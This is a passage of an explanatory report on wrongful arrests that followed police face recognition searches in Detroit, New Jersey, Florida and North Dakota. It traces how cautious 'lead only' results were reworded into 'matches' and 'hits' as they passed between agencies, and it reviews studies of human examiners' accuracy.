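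The report Detroit received carried a clear, prominent warning in capitals. It began, "THIS DOCUMENT IS NOT A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION," and added that the result was just a lead and did not give police grounds for an arrest. It ended, "FURTHER INVESTIGATION IS NEEDED TO DEVELOP PROBABLE CAUSE TO ARREST." Red ink highlighted the words "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY".

A detective could hardly misread that as permission to make an arrest, but the same words could accompany any lead, strong or weak. They stated what Detroit could not do with the result but did not mention that it came from a poor image, a ninth-place candidate and two algorithms that disagreed. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, the 2024 settlement requires examiners to tell detectives, courts and attorneys about the factors that make a search less reliable.

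The probe image itself could have served as a warning if readers had a good copy. Rodney Cox, the precinct's captain at the time, said at his deposition that he couldn't make out the man's face in a black-and-white copy of the report (*Depo. Rodney Cox* (2024)). Coulson called the copy shown to her "very bad" and said Detroit had received a much better one. It is therefore unclear what the detectives saw in 2019.

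On a brighter screen, Cox could see that the picture was pixelated, the man wore a cap, and his head was turned. He thought this might make the face difficult to compare by eye. He would not call it a bad image for face recognition, because he didn't know how the software worked and it might be "a lot better" than the old methods. His caution was reasonable, but it shows how a detective can see that a picture is poor and still assume that the software could process it accurately.

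### From "viable candidate" to "hit"

When Williams's lawyer, Phil Mayor, said that the search had "identified" his client as an investigative lead, Coulson objected, "I would not use identified." She also rejected his suggestion that police send her photos of people they want to identify. She said they send a photo "in search of an investigative lead", and she looks for "a viable candidate", meaning somebody the police should look into further. She accepted that this person might be the wrong one.

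The distinction was hard to maintain even inside the state police. Howard also spoke of viable candidates, but when Mayor asked whether her training helped her "make accurate identifications", she said yes. She also agreed when he described a high score as a sign that the algorithm believes "the match is correct". The words were his, so her answers are only weak evidence of how the unit normally talks. Coulson acknowledged that officers sometimes tell her they want a search to identify who committed a crime.

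In July 2019, Andrew Rutebuka of Detroit's crime intelligence unit emailed the state police to ask how many searches had come back with "positive investigative leads", according to the *Deposition Duces Tecum of John Fennessey*. He probably meant searches that had produced a name. But the printed warning states that a lead is not a "positive" identification.

Senior officers in Detroit seem to have understood the limits. Cox testified that the report alone would not have justified a warrant request and that detectives should have looked for other evidence. James Craig, then police chief, said publicly that the technology would misidentify people "96 percent of the time" if officers used it by itself. The ACLU's complaint gives no data for this figure, but Craig clearly did not regard a lead as an identification.

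Donald Bussa, the detective who inherited the case, had much less guidance. He took over on May 14, 2019, two months after the report arrived, and had become a detective that same year. In the *Bussa Detective Donald combined transcripts* (2024), he testified that he had received no training in face recognition, photo lineups or investigative techniques when he started. He learned by asking co-workers, who gave him conflicting answers, and tended to follow whichever colleague he trusted most. Howard said the state police trained Detroit's crime intelligence unit but not Detroit's investigators, who had not asked for training. She agreed that an investigator needs to consider image quality when weighing a lead.

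Bussa looked for further evidence, as the warning required. He tried to arrange a photo lineup with people who had been in the store, but Shinola was reluctant to involve its staff. He turned instead to Katherine Johnston, a loss-prevention contractor who had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft. Cox, who later looked into the case, believed that Bussa had first asked the prosecutor's office and been told he could.

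On July 30, Johnston compared six photos with a still from the store's video and chose Williams. According to the ACLU, another detective had already told her there was a face recognition "match". Her choice was not independent evidence, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the footage and she confirmed only that same resemblance.

Bussa wrote the warrant request the same day, stating, "Facial recognition came back with a hit for suspect Robert Julian-Borchak Williams." Its account of the investigation did not repeat the printed warning or mention the quality of the image. Cox pointed out that prosecutors also receive a packet of documents, and he testified that face recognition "was included in the packet". Prosecutors may therefore have received the warning even though the detective's summary omitted it.

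In under five months, the description of Coulson's search result changed from "viable candidate" to "lead", then "match", then "hit". Coulson, who knew the most about the search, had used the most cautious term.

### How accurate human reviewers are

The Williams search is only one case, so it is little evidence of how often reviewers choose wrongly. Experiments can measure that because the researchers know who is in each photo. The experiment closest to Coulson's task is in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), by David White and colleagues. They asked people to find an applicant's face in a short list of candidates, which software used to screen Australian passport applications had picked from a large gallery of passport photos.

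Untrained students made errors on more than half of the lists of adults. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had far more training and experience, beat both groups by about 20 percentage points. The photos were much clearer than a shop's surveillance still, and each list had far fewer than 243 faces, so the task was in some ways easier than Coulson's. But the participants could not spend as long on each face as an examiner can on a criminal case.

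Specialists do better still with plenty of time. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) gave examiners up to three months to judge 20 difficult pairs of photos. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the median examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. This is good evidence for using specialists, but the examiners were judging pairs the researchers had put together and did not have to pick one face from hundreds of lookalikes.

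Completing a training course does not make someone a specialist. Towler and colleagues (2019), in *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?*, tested 152 novices and 236 practitioners before and after courses that agencies use. Courses lasting an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, though 93% of the trainees believed they had got better. A three-day course in feature-by-feature comparison produced small gains, and only on some tests. Coulson had taken courses from the FBI and a private company as well as in-house training, but none of these studies can show how accurate she was.

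Other experiments support Michigan's decision to keep examiners away from the scores, but raise doubts about its peer review. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some first saw a decision that a pair showed the same person or different people. This moved their ratings a full step on the scale toward that decision, and it made no difference whether they thought a computer or a human had made it. Yankowski and Johnston were in a similar position when they looked at Williams's photo, although Yankowski, unlike the volunteers, had professional experience.

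Rank can mislead experts too. Dror and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, slipped 3,680 computer-generated lists of fingerprints into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied where the right print appeared. The examiners were more likely to wrongly identify a print as a match when it was near the top of a list, even when the right print was further down. The study used fingerprints, not faces, but the examiners believed the cases were real, which is rare in experiments on faces.

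Information about the case can also sway an examiner. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, and said the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification. Only one examiner stood by the original decision. The false information pointed toward innocence and the group was tiny, so the test can't show how strongly a criminal record or a detective's suspicions would push a face examiner toward guilt. Michigan's request form kept most such information from Coulson, but a list that mixes mug shots with license photos can still reveal which candidates have been arrested before.

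## How results change when they pass through fusion centers

Detroit police sent their request to one agency, which replied to them directly. A fusion center can pass a request to a center in another state or to an investigator the detective has never contacted. Two New Jersey cases from 2019 are documented well enough to trace. In one, police arrested Nijeer Parks for crimes he did not commit. In the other, Francisco Arteaga denied a robbery, spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial and then pleaded guilty.

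### The request form and its warning

New Jersey's fusion center is the Regional Operations Intelligence Center (ROIC), a division of the state police. In 2019, a local detective could request a face search by filling in the center's form and sending an image. An investigator at the center ran the search and replied with a candidate or said there was none.

The form's instructions were to treat a "possible match" only as an investigative lead and to confirm it with other evidence. It ended, "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST." The form became public through Parks's lawsuit. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), an outside group's argument supporting his case, quotes it.

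New Jersey printed its warning on the request form, while Michigan printed an almost identical one on the report that delivered the candidate. A detective fills in the request before there is any result to be careful with, so the form cannot describe the weaknesses of that search. Colleagues who hear about the result later may never see the form.

Similar warnings were common at the time. The International Association of Chiefs of Police called a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more". A training manual in Hennepin County, Minnesota, said that face recognition "is NOT a method to positively identify an individual". The ACLU of Maryland says police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests.

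The form may have been the only guidance available to detectives in Woodbridge, the town whose police arrested Parks. They could request searches through the ROIC, but several testified that the department had never trained them in face recognition. The department still had no policy on it at the end of 2022.

### From "possible hit" to "the same person"

On January 26, 2019, two Woodbridge officers confronted a man accused of stealing snacks from a Hampton Inn. He gave them a Tennessee driver's license, which turned out to be fake, then fled in a rental car and hit a police car, according to The New York Times' *Another Arrest, and Jail Time, Due to a Bad Facial Recognition Match* (2020). CNN reported that two witnesses told police the license photo showed the man they had seen. Their statements linked the man to the photo, but did not link Parks to either.

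The picture lost quality before it was searched. An officer photographed the license with a cellphone, at low resolution and with a shadow across it. Someone pasted that photo into a flyer, saved the flyer as a PDF and emailed it. Seamus Lyons, an investigator at the Rockland County Sheriff's Department in New York, extracted the picture, cropped and resized it and, in his words, "altered the photo on the license a little to get the pixels clear". The image he searched was blurry, with heavy shadow over the sides and bottom third of the face and a mark, possibly the license's watermark, across the forehead.

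The search returned Parks, who lived 30 miles from Woodbridge. The table lists how people described that result, from Lyons's first email to the lawsuit years later. Lyons sent that email to Sergeant Tapia, the Woodbridge detective who had requested the search.

| Wording | Who wrote it | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| "possible hit" | Lyons, in an email to Tapia | The software had given Parks's photo a score of 594 out of 1,000 |
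| "that's him" | Tapia, replying within half an hour | Tapia had seen Parks's photo |
| "high number hit" | Lyons, in a later email | Nothing about the score, which was still 594 |
| "high profile comparison" and "it is the same person" | Tapia, in a warrant application | Tapia had compared the photos, but had no results from the forensic evidence |
| "high profile comparison", with no mention of face recognition | Officer Lyszyk, in a second warrant application | Lyszyk had looked at one photo of Parks after hearing of a match |
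| the software "matched" the license photo to Parks | Lawyers for the police, defending the lawsuit | The criminal case had ended in dismissal |

Most of the uncertainty disappeared in the half hour before Tapia's reply. He had not been at the hotel, so he knew the thief's face only from the license photo and could only compare that with the photo Lyons had sent. The software had already selected Parks because the two photos looked alike. Tapia seems to have understood that the result was tentative, because he told another officer during the investigation that "we might have a possible lead on the person".

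Lyons also strengthened his own wording, from "possible hit" to "high number hit". When lawyers later asked him about the score of 594, he said it was "not a very high number". The ACLU treats the score as a sign of a weak candidate. Lyons's testimony supports that, but confirming it would require knowing how the algorithm has performed on comparable images.

The phrase "high profile comparison" appears in neither the search result nor Lyons's emails. The ACLU says Tapia made it up, but it could also be a garbled version of "high number hit". A judge could not have known what it meant, and it sounds like a technical category for strong results.

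Tapia wrote in his application that he had sent the picture for face recognition, but he did not mention the form's warning, the poor quality of the image or Lyons's alterations. He wrote that "[t]he suspect was identified as Nijeer Parks". He also wrote that he had compared the fake license with Parks's real New Jersey license, but the ACLU says he used an old arrest photo. Police had collected fingerprints and objects likely to carry the thief's DNA, and Tapia did not mention that they were still waiting for the results.

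Lyszyk wrote his application after Tapia's and repeated some of its language. Unlike Tapia, he had met the thief at the hotel, so his opinion could have been useful if he had picked Parks from a properly run lineup. Instead, a colleague told him that face recognition had produced a match and showed him a single photo. Lawyers for the police later called this a "confirmatory identification", although neither officer had mentioned it to the judge.

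Lyszyk's application named Lyons and a Sergeant Dey of the Palisades Interstate Parkway police as the source of the comparison. A judge reading it could easily have assumed that two investigators had recognized Parks by ordinary means. Lyszyk also wrote that the hotel manager had told police "Parks was the suspect". He later admitted that this was false, since the manager did not know who Parks was.

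When Parks heard that police were looking for him, he went to the station to clear his name. They arrested him, and he spent ten days in jail. He later obtained proof from Western Union that he had been sending money from a pharmacy in another town at the time of the theft. The case ended in November 2019.

### Who searched for Parks

Tapia wrote in his application that he had sent the picture to two fusion centers, the ROIC and the New York State Intelligence Center, and had "received" the comparison, as if one of the centers had made it. Both centers told The New York Times that they had not made it. The newspaper could not establish how the request had reached Lyons and Dey, neither of whom responded to its questions. The request may have reached them as a forwarded email with the flyer attached.

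The centers' denials could mean that they had searched for the man and found nobody, or that they had never searched. Two failed searches might have been a reason to doubt the candidate Lyons found, but the denials would be no evidence either way if neither center had searched. A judge reading the application would not have known to ask whether the centers had searched.

Later accounts of the case also differ on who ran the search. Dillon Reisman, a lawyer with the ACLU of New Jersey, writes that the officer emailed the picture to police in Rockland County. Biometric Update's *ACLU wants trial to prove police agency was wrong in biometrics-based arrest* says that the ROIC ran the search and reported the "possible hit". The most reliable account is the ACLU's brief, which cites Lyons's emails and testimony.

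It was also unclear which software had been used. The first news report named Clearview AI, based on a claim in Parks's lawsuit. His lawyer then told The New York Times that he had inferred this from media reports and now believed he was wrong. Clearview's founder said that officers affiliated with the fusion centers were not using the product at the time. By 2024 Parks was suing a different software company, Idemia.

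It was also unclear which photo of Parks the software had found. Police described it in their report as a license photo, which would suggest it came from a government gallery. Two years after the arrest, CNN reported that Parks and his lawyer still did not know which photo it was or where it had come from. Without that information, a defendant can't find out how old the photo was, how many other people were in the gallery or why he was in it.

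In January 2024 the police were asking a federal judge to reject Parks's claims without a trial. The ACLU-NJ said the case could be the first in which a judge with a full record of the evidence ruled on whether police were liable for misusing face recognition. According to the website Humanoid Liability, Woodbridge instead settled for $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The website dates the settlement to 2023, which must be wrong if the case was still before the judge the following January.

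### One center finds nobody, another finds Arteaga

The court record in Arteaga's case does include a search that found nobody. After an armed man robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, on November 29, 2019, detectives sent a still from the surveillance footage to the ROIC. An investigator there reported no matches and offered to search again if they could provide a better image, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023).

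The detectives did not take up the offer. Instead they sent everything the cameras had recorded to the Real Time Crime Center, a unit of the New York Police Department, where a detective took a new still from the footage, searched the center's databases and offered Arteaga as a "possible match". His mug shot was in the databases because of two earlier convictions in New York for offenses other than robbery, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024).

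It was reasonable to search again in New York, although Arteaga said that police had gone "window-shopping for a suspect". West New York is just across the Hudson River from Manhattan, so the robber could easily have had a record there, and a detective with the full footage might find a clearer frame than the one New Jersey had searched. But anyone judging the result of the New York search also needed to know about the earlier one in New Jersey.

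The "no matches" result could have come from a gallery that lacked the robber's photo or from a poor image, as could the FBI's empty result in Robert Williams's case. The New Jersey investigator asked for a better image, which suggests that he thought quality was at least part of the problem.

How much an empty search should lower confidence in a later candidate depends on how far the two galleries overlap. Take the earlier strict-threshold example, in which the first candidate was right 93% of the time when there was a 50% chance that the person was in the gallery. An empty search happens 95% of the time when the person is absent, but only 14% of the time when they are present. It therefore cuts the chance that they are in the gallery:

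(0.5 × 0.14) / (0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 13%

If a second agency then searches a gallery of the same people, with the same error rates, and gets a candidate, that candidate has about a 71% chance of being right, not 93%. This assumes that the two searches make mistakes independently, which is probably not quite true when they use the same footage.

The opposite happens when the galleries have no people in common. Suppose the robber has a 30% chance of being in New Jersey's gallery, a 30% chance of being in New York's and a 40% chance of being in neither. An empty New Jersey search raises the chance that he is in New York's to about 43%, so a candidate from New York becomes slightly more credible. Arteaga lived in New York and said he had never been to New Jersey, so he may not have been in the ROIC's gallery. If he wasn't, its failure to find him was little evidence in his favor. The doubt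 it raised about the image was more relevant, because New York's still came from the same footage.

Repeated searching also produces more wrong names. If police search three galleries that don't contain the culprit, and each search has a 20% chance of producing a name anyway, the chance of at least one wrong name is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

### What New Jersey courts ordered police to disclose

After New York supplied Arteaga's photo, detectives showed separate photo lineups to the employee and the store's manager, who had not been there during the robbery but thought she had seen the robber earlier. Both chose Arteaga. The trial judge concluded that the software had supplied "nothing more than a photograph" resembling the still, and that the witnesses' choices had justified the arrest.

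The defense asked for 13 items about the New York search, including the software's name and version, its source code and error rates, the original and edited probe images, the candidate list with scores, details of the gallery, and the analyst's notes and qualifications. None of them specifically covered the search by New Jersey's own center.

Prosecutors provided two of the items, the photo of Arteaga with its score and the top ten candidates for each still. Even these two items showed that the search was more complicated than "possible match" suggested. Many of the results contained two candidate lists for one probe image, so the appeals court inferred that New York had searched more than one database or used more than one face recognition system.

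The trial judge refused to order the rest, reasoning that New York's records were outside the prosecutor's control. In June 2023 the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision and ordered prosecutors to provide the other 11 items. The court was not persuaded that New York's police were separate from the prosecution, because they had run the search at New Jersey's request and had already supplied some records. It also rejected the argument that Arteaga should subpoena the material himself. It put the burden of obtaining the information on the state because the technology was new and untested in New Jersey's courts, and its errors might help clear him.

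The court let the witnesses' identifications stand as evidence, but recognized that they depended on the search. If the search had returned the wrong candidate, it reasoned, a lineup built around him would leave the witness "with no actual perpetrator to choose". The defense therefore needed to be able to test how reliable the software was, even if prosecutors never mentioned it to a jury.

Arteaga never got the information. Prosecutors said they could not provide it, largely because the search had taken place in another state, although they had not made that argument on appeal. He pleaded guilty rather than stay in jail to fight the case, saying he wanted to go home to his children, so his plea is weak evidence that New York had identified the right man. No court ever examined the search's reliability. In 2024 Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office told New Jersey Monitor that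 defense lawyers in other cases were still not receiving this information.

The state's supreme court narrowed the ruling in June 2026, in a murder case from Jersey City. An officer had searched a system that covers New Jersey and New York, using a photo from an Instagram profile, and reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles. The four pages that prosecutors later disclosed appear to come from two searches. Miles ranked eighth of ten candidates in one, while five photos of him filled the first five places in the other, a much stronger result. Readers could not learn either ranking from the phrase "positive match". The state police had no record of a request, and the public defender's office told the court it was "very unclear" where the results had come from.

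Justice Fasciale wrote for a unanimous court in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) that judges should not automatically apply the 13-item list from Arteaga's case. Prosecutors had to identify the software, database and operator, and show how police had used the system, including the probe image, any edits to it and the photos the search returned. They did not have to hand over the source code unless Miles showed a particular need for it.

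The advocacy group EPIC described this as a duty to disclose any use of face recognition in a criminal case in *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026). Under the opinion's slightly more cautious wording, such basic information will be the minimum for a fair trial "in most cases". The opinion does not specifically address searches that find nobody, but Fasciale wrote that information about how police had used the technology was relevant "regardless of how many searches were performed", which gives defendants an argument for seeing those searches too.

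## How results pass between neighboring police departments

Neighboring police departments can exchange face search results by email, without a request form like the one New Jersey's fusion center had. A detective who has a picture of an unidentified suspect sends it to nearby agencies in a bulletin, a short notice asking whether anyone knows the person. Someone at another agency runs the picture through face search software and replies with a name.

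Police circulated bulletins long before face recognition existed, and the traditional reply comes from an officer who has met the suspect. A name from a face search comes back through the same channel and can look like an identification by someone who knows the person. It looked that way to the Maryland police who heard only that someone had "recognized" Kimberlee Williams.

When a search request is emailed without a form, nobody has to record which image they searched, with what software or against which gallery. The reply carries no warning unless the sender types one. An agency that searched and found nobody may not reply, so the detective can't tell whether it ran the search or never opened the email. If five agencies search the same picture, the detective may hear only from the one whose software produced a name, even though every extra search raises the chance of a wrong name.

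Two wrongful arrests show what information can be lost when one department passes a result to another. Most of what is known about Robert Dillon's case in Florida comes from the complaint in his lawsuit. The account of Angela Lipps's North Dakota case comes largely from the police, whose explanations changed.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under 12 to leave with him, and asked again after she refused. He left after she called her mother. The next morning, Officer David Cohill watched the restaurant's surveillance footage and took two photos with his cellphone. The ACLU believes he was photographing a computer screen, and describes the pictures as low-resolution, with the man's face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

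The complaint makes this claim "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they think are true but can't yet prove. It uses the same phrase for most of its claims about the face search.

Officer Scott O'Connell took over the case a week later. The restaurant's manager, Brenda Wilson, told him the man was a "regular customer" she had seen several times before. O'Connell looked through booking photos and the county's sex offender registry without finding a suspect. On November 27 he sent a bulletin to surrounding agencies.

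According to the complaint, he attached Cohill's cellphone photos, although he had the footage and could have sent a frame directly from it. Photographing a screen adds glare, distorts the colors and loses detail. The complaint cites guidance from a federal forensic standards body, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees, that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes and may need more in poor conditions. It alleges that the image of the man in McDonald's fell below the minimum but gives no measurement.

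Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office received the bulletin and submitted the pictures for a face search. On December 15 he emailed O'Connell, who wrote in his notes that, according to Walters, the photos had gone through "a facial recognition program" and "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

The 93% is a similarity score, not the chance that Dillon was the man. The notes leave out the program's name, the gallery it searched and the fact that Dillon came from a list of candidates.

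The complaint attributes the phrase to Walters, but it quotes O'Connell's notes and his later warrant application. O'Connell may have copied the email or put it in his own words.

The table lists what the ACLU believes Walters left out of his email, and what it sees no sign that O'Connell asked him for.

| Information | Walters left it out | O'Connell did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| How many candidates the search returned | Alleged | Alleged |
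| The other candidates' scores | Alleged | Alleged |
| The quality of the searched image | Alleged | Alleged |
| The candidate list itself | Not specifically alleged | Alleged |
| Which algorithm ran the search | Not specifically alleged | Alleged |
| A warning that the result was only a lead | Alleged | Not specifically alleged |

The email itself would resolve most of the open questions in the middle column. The ACLU also believes that no colleague checked Walters's choice before he sent it, whereas Michigan's examiners needed at least one other person to approve a lead. If the allegations are right, O'Connell could have obtained most of the missing information by sending Walters a short reply, since Walters had run the search and presumably still had access to the results.

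### What the detective did with the name

On the day the email arrived, O'Connell checked local records and found that the Jacksonville Beach police had never dealt with Dillon. Then he phoned Dillon. Dillon recalls O'Connell saying he was looking at Dillon's mug shot and the surveillance footage, and telling him, "I'm convinced it was you."

Dillon answered that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach, and had never been there, though he had passed its exit on the highway. He also described a scar from skin cancer that ran from his hairline to his nose. An officer could have looked for that scar in the footage, but the complaint says O'Connell did not, and that he did not record the call in his file.

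In January 2024 another officer showed Wilson six photos, including one of Dillon. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. The ACLU argues that her choice only repeated the software's result, as Johnston's had in Detroit. It adds that the other five men were in the lineup because they resembled Dillon, not the man in the footage. It says witnesses picked the software's wrong candidate from a photo lineup in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests.

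Wilson was a better witness than Johnston, who had seen the Detroit thief only on video. Wilson was at work that night, though she was busy and did not hear everything the man said to the girl. She also believed she knew him from earlier visits, which gave her choice of Dillon more weight. But Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and was unlikely to be a regular, so if she was right about the earlier visits, he was an unlikely suspect. Nobody showed the girl any photos.

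O'Connell also asked for license plate records. An analyst at the sheriff's office reported that cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This was weak evidence of innocence, because he could have traveled another way or missed the cameras, but it agreed with what he had said on the phone.

The case record then has no entries for six months. On July 31, 2024, O'Connell asked for a warrant, using the sentence about the "93% match" from his notes. He described Dillon as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters", which presented a search result as an identification by a named officer. According to the complaint, he left out Dillon's denial, the license plate result, the "regular customer" remark, the distance from Fort Myers and the quality of the image.

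A judge signed the warrant the next day. Police arrested Dillon at home on August 26 and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24.

### How the Florida agencies responded

The Jacksonville Beach police's lead-only rule required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the software's results, but it did not explain how to make that determination. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably think a photo lineup was enough. The rule also covered only Florida's FACES system, and the complaint does not explicitly identify the system Walters used.

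The department would say publicly only that it submits all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to go ahead. The department did not explain why this request left out so much.

Sheriff T.K. Waters, whom Dillon is suing in his official capacity, said that he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered him a "facial recognition hit" as probable cause. His comment fits the usual policy on how detectives should use leads, but it doesn't address the allegation against his own office, which is about how a sergeant described a result.

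After Dillon sued, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, said that face recognition results "are never 'matches'". It also said that O'Connell, the Jacksonville Beach officer, had been wrong to find probable cause solely from a photo the software returned. "Solely" is slightly unfair to him, because he also had Wilson's choice, though it added little. If O'Connell's notes are accurate, he got the word "match" from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office.

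The same office seems to have used similar wording in Jalil Richardson's case. The ACLU says that in an auto theft investigation, the office's staff ran a suspect's picture through face recognition, which returned Richardson's photo as one of several possible candidates. They called the result an "85% match". According to the complaint, their only other step was to show the victim a photo lineup. Richardson was at work in Charlotte, about 400 miles away, at the time of the theft.

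Here the office that ran the search also made the arrest, so "85% match" did not come from a misunderstanding between two departments. The similar phrases in the two investigations make it more likely that "93% match" was Walters's wording and that O'Connell repeated it. But both examples come from one side of one lawsuit.

In the 2015 Jacksonville case, an analyst identified Willie Allen Lynch as the likely perpetrator despite his low match score. The detectives later conceded that they, too, had never received photos of the other candidates. The analyst testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. Lynch has maintained that the software picked the wrong man.

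### Angela Lipps and the photo on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts in Fargo, North Dakota, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Police in neighboring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, used Clearview AI to search for the photo on a fake ID from their own case. Clearview searches pictures from the internet, so it can return people from anywhere. The search returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away.

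West Fargo's police later said that Clearview had "identified a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", as Sottile reported in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. Their chief called what they sent to Fargo "intelligence information", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). They gave these cautious descriptions after the arrest became news, so the message that Fargo received in 2025 may have been worded differently.

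The two departments also describe the exchange differently. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said West Fargo "forwarded" the information. West Fargo police said they shared it at Fargo's request, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*.

A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media pictures and her Tennessee driver's license. He or a colleague wrote in court documents that she appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. The department sent the case to prosecutors on June 2, and a judge issued a warrant on July 1, according to the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026).

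US Marshals arrested Lipps on July 14. She spent more than five months in jail, first in Tennessee and then in North Dakota. Her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, and prosecutors, police and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges on December 23. She left jail the next day.

### The photo nobody had searched

Zibolski said at a press conference on March 24, 2026, that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had sent in the surveillance photos along with the picture on the ID. Local reports describe this assumption slightly differently. According to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), the detectives thought that Fargo's own surveillance photos had gone to the state intelligence center. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now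 under review*, they thought West Fargo had submitted photos to the state's system. In all versions, the detectives wrongly believed that someone had searched the surveillance photos.

The difference matters because, as Zibolski himself pointed out, a fake ID does not have to show the person who carries it. A fraudster might use a stranger's picture, perhaps one copied from social media. Clearview could then correctly identify the person in the photo, even though that person did not commit the crime.

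It is unclear whether that happened to Lipps. West Fargo's phrase "similar features" suggests that the ID showed a lookalike. If it showed Lipps herself, the software's match was correct, and a better algorithm would not have protected her.

Zibolski said the detectives also assumed that the ID in West Fargo's case was the one used in a Fargo incident on May 9, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. So the lead pointed to the woman in Fargo's footage only if Lipps was the person in the ID photo, the photo showed the woman who carried the ID, and the same woman committed the Fargo fraud.

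Made-up figures show how quickly such a chain weakens. Suppose the chances are 80% for the face search, 50% for the ID showing its user and 80% for the two cases involving the same woman. If these chances are independent, all three links hold only 32% of the time:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32

The face search bears only on the first of these figures, and a perfect search would raise the total to just 40%.

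The detective's comparison of Lipps with the video could have made up for this, since it didn't rely on the ID. It was the only comparison between Lipps and the woman in the footage, and the detective already had Lipps's name when he made it. But if he thought the software had already identified Lipps from the surveillance photos, he would have seen his own comparison as a second opinion. Lipps claims in her lawsuit that she and the woman differed in build, facial features and tattoos, according to A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026).

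### The system Fargo's commanders did not know about

Zibolski at first described the search as "an AI function through the North Dakota State Intelligence Center" (O'Neal, *Grandmother Held Without Bail After AI Software Error*). On March 17 he said his department had no face recognition of its own but used "national databases" (Prairie Public, *Zibolski*, 2026). In an interview around the same time, he said he did not believe his department had made mistakes and that the software's result "wasn't the sole reason" for the case (WDAY Radio, *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*).

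A week later he said that Fargo's senior officers had not known West Fargo had bought its own system and "would not have allowed that to be used". He had learned of the mistake over the photos only the previous Thursday, more than nine months after his department sent the case to prosecutors.

The chief's detectives may have known all along where the lead came from, particularly if they had asked West Fargo for it. But the chief still did not know when he publicly defended the investigation. Either the case file did not make the source clear or the people briefing him had not checked it.

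West Fargo's police paid Clearview $1,000 in 2020, according to a city budget record cited in Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department*. Fargo's commanders could therefore have found out that their neighbor had been a customer, though the record does not prove that West Fargo used Clearview continuously until 2025.

Even the chief's correction shows how easily a possible match can be called an identification. He told reporters that West Fargo's system had "made that identification of Ms. Lipps", then added, "It's not an identification, it's a potential suspect."

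### Two decisions on the same lead

West Fargo's police did not ask prosecutors to charge Lipps, saying they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over the fraud in their city. The radio station KSJB reported that WDAY, a local television station, found the police considered the software's result insufficient by itself. In the wider Fargo area, police reports named Lipps as the prime suspect in four of seven cases.

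West Fargo, which ran the search, therefore drew a more cautious conclusion from it than Fargo did. Fargo may have had evidence that West Fargo lacked, and Zibolski said his detectives had taken other steps, which he would not describe while the case was open. West Fargo's decision would still have been useful to anyone reviewing Fargo's request for charges, but it is unclear whether Fargo's detectives or prosecutors knew about it at the time.

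After Zibolski discovered the mistake, his department sent the surveillance photos to the state center, which returned other potential suspects. Those results do little to clear Lipps, because the center's gallery may not include people from Tennessee and its candidates could also be lookalikes. Lipps's bank records are much stronger evidence. But the new search gave Fargo a list of candidates based on a picture of the woman who was actually in the bank, and Fargo should have had such a list before it sought a warrant.

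Email also failed to carry news in the other direction. Fargo's police say they learned on December 5 that Lipps was in custody. But six Fargo detectives received an email about her arrest in July, Kramer reported in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*. Zibolski said that the county had no easy way to tell his department about such arrests. That may explain why nobody alerted the police when she reached the county jail in October, but it doesn't explain what happened to the July email. When six people get the same message, each can easily assume that another will deal with it.

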